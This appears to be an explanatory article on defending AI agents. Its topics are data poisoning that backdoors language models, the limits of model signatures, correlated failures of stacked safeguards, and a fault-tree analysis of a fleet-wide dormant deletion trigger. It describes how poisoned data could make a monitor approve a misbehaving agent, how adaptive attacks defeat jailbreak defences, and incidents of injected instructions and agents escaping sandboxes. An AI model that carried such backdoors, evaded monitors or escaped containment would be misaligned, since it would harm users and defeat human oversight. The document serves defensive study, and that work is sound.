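This weakens data review, because larger models require more work from the defender but not from the attacker. If clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, one document in 29,000 was poisoned for the smallest model and one in 620,000 for the largest. By the earlier formula, n ≈ 3/p, a reviewer who reads documents at random needs to read about 86,000 for the smallest model and about 1.9 million for the largest to have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one.

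An attacker may also be able to plant far more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could control 0.27% of a typical training dataset by editing Wikipedia. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to backdoor the largest model they tested.

Automatic filtering is more promising than random reading. A filter doesn't have to find every poisoned document, since removing 60% of the 250 would leave 100, which was too few in this experiment. False alarms matter less here than in runtime monitoring, because a developer can discard flagged documents without reading them, and losing 0.1% of a large dataset would probably do no harm.

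But an attacker can compensate for filtering by planting more poisoned documents. If a filter misses a share m of them, planting 250/m leaves about 250 in the data. If it misses 10%, the attacker needs to plant 2,500, which is still a tiny share of the web. Random tokens are also unusually easy to filter, and a payload in ordinary prose would be harder to catch. Souly and colleagues cite another experiment in which a model learned the attacker's chosen response even though that response never appeared in the training data.

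In this experiment, Souly and colleagues used only a simple payload, writing gibberish, and did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Matsuoka points out that the gibberish experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a much larger model something as complex as stealing data.

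### What a model's signature proves

To sign a model, its publisher computes a short fingerprint of the files and signs it with a private key. A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since somebody with that key signed them, so it can reveal whether a download site has swapped the weights. It doesn't show that nobody planted a backdoor during training. A developer whose data contained the 250 documents would unknowingly sign the backdoored model, as SolarWinds did with software containing the SUNBURST backdoor.

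A signature on the weights alone also leaves out much of what controls an agent. A model's files include templates that arrange the text of each prompt, and Matsuoka notes that somebody can alter these without changing the weights. A fingerprint of the weights also doesn't cover the agent's memory, startup instructions or plugins. He recommends recording signed versions or fingerprints of all these parts and treating any change as a new release.

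Signing everything would still not stop an attacker who gets into the publisher's release process. In July 2025 an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add an instruction to Amazon's Q Developer extension, which connects a coding agent to a text editor. The instruction was for the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. The build process automatically included it in an official release, which a signature would have correctly identified as Amazon's. According to Matsuoka, the instruction failed only because of a syntax error.

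People also modify public models for good reasons, by training them further, merging them or compressing them. The original developer's signature doesn't cover a modified version, so whoever made that version needs to sign it. Its users have to trust everyone who changed the model.

### Separate programmers, shared failures

None of these layers is reliable enough alone, so it matters whether they fail together. Worn-out machine parts often fail independently, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that design faults may not. Software engineers tested this in the 1980s on N-version programming, in which several people separately write a program from the same specification and the system uses the answer most of the programs give.

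Knight and Leveson published the best-known test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before entering the experiment. Each got a different set of cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

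Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared each version's 241 results per input with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But several versions often failed on the same input, and in some cases eight did. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently, at the 99% confidence level.

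Supporters of the method, led by Algirdas Avizienis at the University of California, Los Angeles, blamed the result on inexperienced programmers and poor development methods. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that, where the data allowed a comparison, their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments. They found no evidence that the critics had tested whether programs fail independently. A group led by NASA did test this, using a development method close to the one the critics favoured, and also rejected the assumption of independence.

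The reply gives failure rates for single versions and for groups of three. The last column below shows the approximate failure rate that three independent versions would have, calculated as 3p² − 2p³, where p is the average failure rate of one version.

| Experiment | Versions | One version | Three versions | Three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 0.0000015 |
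| NASA | 20 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Kelly | 18 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Diversity helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where three versions together failed about 17 times less often than one. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been nearly 500-fold. Combining Kelly's versions helped little because each was so unreliable, and it would have helped little even if they had failed independently. His inputs may have been unusually difficult, however.

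Knight and Leveson found that when versions failed together, the faults responsible often looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the program, but the same inputs exposed them. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

A short formula shows why difficult inputs are enough. Let d(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that two separately written versions both fail is

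E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d)

where E is the average and Var the variance. The versions fail independently on average only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally difficult.

Safeguards against attacks can also fail together even if they share no component or supplier, because some attacks are harder for all of them to catch. Suppose that safeguards of one kind each miss 2% of easy attacks and 82% of hard ones, and that one attack in ten is hard. Each safeguard then misses 10% of attacks overall. If their misses are independent within each group of attacks, three safeguards together miss 5.5% of all attacks, compared with 0.1% if their misses were independent overall. An attacker who uses only hard attacks gets past all three 55% of the time.

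For two different kinds of safeguard, with miss chances d₁(x) and d₂(x), the chance that both miss is

E[d₁d₂] = E[d₁] · E[d₂] + Cov(d₁, d₂)

The covariance, Cov, is negative if attacks that are hard for one safeguard to catch tend to be easy for the other. The pair then catches more attacks than it would if the two failed independently. For example, insecure code might get past a tool-call monitor but still produce a high score on an activation probe, which doesn't depend on recognising the flaw. A defender therefore gains more from adding a safeguard with different weaknesses than from adding another good one of the same kind.

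### When one model checks another

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with this again. Versions from one model may fail together even more often than the programs Knight and Leveson's students wrote, because the model's versions all depend on the same training, while the students had different teachers and experience.

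Judges built from related models can also make the same errors. SilentCall's two Qwen judges shared more false alarms than independent judges would have, but this result covers only one pair from one model family. The test could not compare the attacks each judge missed, which matter more for security than false alarms.

Poisoned training data could make a monitor fail just when the agent it watches misbehaves. If an attacker's documents get into a public dataset that one developer uses to train an agent and another uses to train its monitor, both models could learn to respond to the same trigger. When the trigger appears in the conversation, the agent would misbehave and the monitor, which reads the same conversation, would approve. Using models from different companies reduces this risk only if their training data differs too. Nobody has shown such an attack in use, but the small number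 of documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor makes the attack more plausible.

Attackers can also adapt to each defence. In a study Matsuoka cites, Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and prompt injection. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of many had found almost no successful attacks. The study tested the defences separately, so it doesn't show how a combination would perform, but it shows that the miss rates people would use to predict this can be far too low.

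To show by direct testing, with 95% confidence, that the whole stack misses fewer than one attack in 10,000, a tester needs to run about 30,000 varied attacks without a miss. SilentCall's test used one payload. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly concluded that experiments on aircraft-grade software cannot establish independence at very high levels of reliability, and that arguments from judgement are too weak to replace them.

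Microsoft recommends its own scanner as one component of a wider set of defences, not as a "silver bullet". The sceptical view is that stacking weak detectors creates false assurance, because people multiply the detectors' individual miss rates when nobody has measured how often they miss together, and then cut back elsewhere. The history of N-version programming supports this worry. In 1984, Avizienis suggested that combining program versions that had not been fully tested might both lower costs and raise reliability.

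Both positions fit the experiments. A cheap scanner that catches some backdoors is worth adding, but the combined defences don't justify removing a safeguard or giving an agent wider access until somebody has tested the layers together.

### Routes and cut sets

Matsuoka approaches the problem by asking which conditions an attack needs and which of them a defender can remove. He considers an attack on a whole fleet of AI agents. Each agent carries a dormant instruction to delete everything it can reach, and a later message activates it. Six conditions have to hold:

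- I: the hidden rule is present
- D: it survives until the attacker needs it
- T: something triggers it
- A: the agent gets the authority to act
- W: valuable data is within that authority
- U: detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage

The attack also has to reach many agents. A popular model or plugin can distribute the rule (R_I), or somebody can plant it after release, for example in a shared memory (R_S). In both cases the trigger then has to reach the agents (R_T). Alternatively, infected agents can pass the attack to each other (R_P). With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the attack succeeds if

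I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U ∧ [(R_I ∧ R_T) ∨ (R_S ∧ R_T) ∨ R_P]

A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal blocks every route. It is minimal if removing fewer of them would leave a route open. Each of the six listed conditions is a minimal cut set by itself. The other minimal cut sets are {R_T, R_P} and {R_I, R_S, R_P}.

A scanner that found every backdoored release would remove only R_I. The attacker could still plant the rule in shared memory or let it spread from agent to agent. Filtering prompts for triggers addresses only R_T, so a company that bought both products could still be exposed to spread between agents.

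Spread between agents is also easy to underestimate. In an example with invented numbers, Matsuoka divides a fleet into networked agents and more isolated ones. Each infected networked agent infects 0.75 other networked agents on average, and each infected isolated agent infects 0.45 other isolated ones. Either group alone would see the infection die out. But each infected networked agent also infects 0.40 isolated ones, and each infected isolated agent infects 0.55 networked ones. With a and d for the rates within the groups and b and c for the rates between them, the infection grows if

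b · c > (1 − a) · (1 − d)

Here 0.22 is greater than 0.1375, so the infection grows by about 9% per generation. Two teams that each tested only their own group would wrongly conclude that the fleet was safe.

### Limits outside the model

Matsuoka favours removing A, the agent's authority, and U, the failure to recover. Finding a hidden rule means answering an open-ended question about what a model might do, whereas deciding whether an agent may delete a certain file is an ordinary access decision that a simple program can make the same way every time. That program has to run outside the model and check every action. A list of permissions in the model's instructions isn't enough, because a backdoored model can ignore it.

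Matsuoka describes an experiment called AgentWorm that compared the two kinds of limit. The attack spread between agents by writing instructions into their startup files. Warnings in the agents' prompts cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%, and a sandbox that prevented the agents from changing those files cut it to zero. But none of the 82 public configurations that the researchers could analyse had the sandbox turned on.

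Strict limits can prevent useful work, which may partly explain this neglect. CaMeL, a system that controls how untrusted data affects an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test while maintaining its security guarantee. An operator who finds the restrictions inconvenient may grant exceptions, and each exception lets a backdoor do more.

Limits outside the model are also software, and software has flaws. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face first escaped their test network through a previously unknown vulnerability in a server that stored software packages. Later in the attack, Hugging Face's execution policies blocked an agent's attempt to obtain more credentials through the company's automated build system. Defenders can at least test and repair these limits with familiar methods.

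Permissions don't help when an agent does harm through work it is allowed to do, such as writing code. The cut sets above apply to mass deletion, which is recognisable from the action itself, but not to bad code or slanted advice.

### Recovering from a rule that may be anywhere

Recovery limits destruction even if every detector fails, but it has to cover more for an AI agent than for a conventional program. An agent's hidden rule may be in the weights, the memory, a plugin or a startup file. In May 2026, malware called Mini Shai-Hulud infected about 323 npm packages and added commands to the settings of coding agents and text editors so that it ran again at the next session. Replacing the model or clearing its conversations would not have removed those commands.

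Restoring a backup can bring the rule back, because a rule that stayed dormant for months will also be in months of backups. Matsuoka therefore recommends rebuilding an agent's memory from records of known origin instead of restoring the whole database. Other agents must not synchronise their old memories with the rebuilt one, or they may reinfect it.

The backups themselves need protection from the agents. Matsuoka recommends credentials that ordinary agents don't have, rules that stop agents from shortening how long copies are kept, and at least one copy that is offline or under separate administration. A company can use that copy to restore deleted files without learning what the trigger was. Backups don't help against theft, because a stolen document can't be made secret again, so the limits on what an agent can read and where it can send data have to stop the first attempt.
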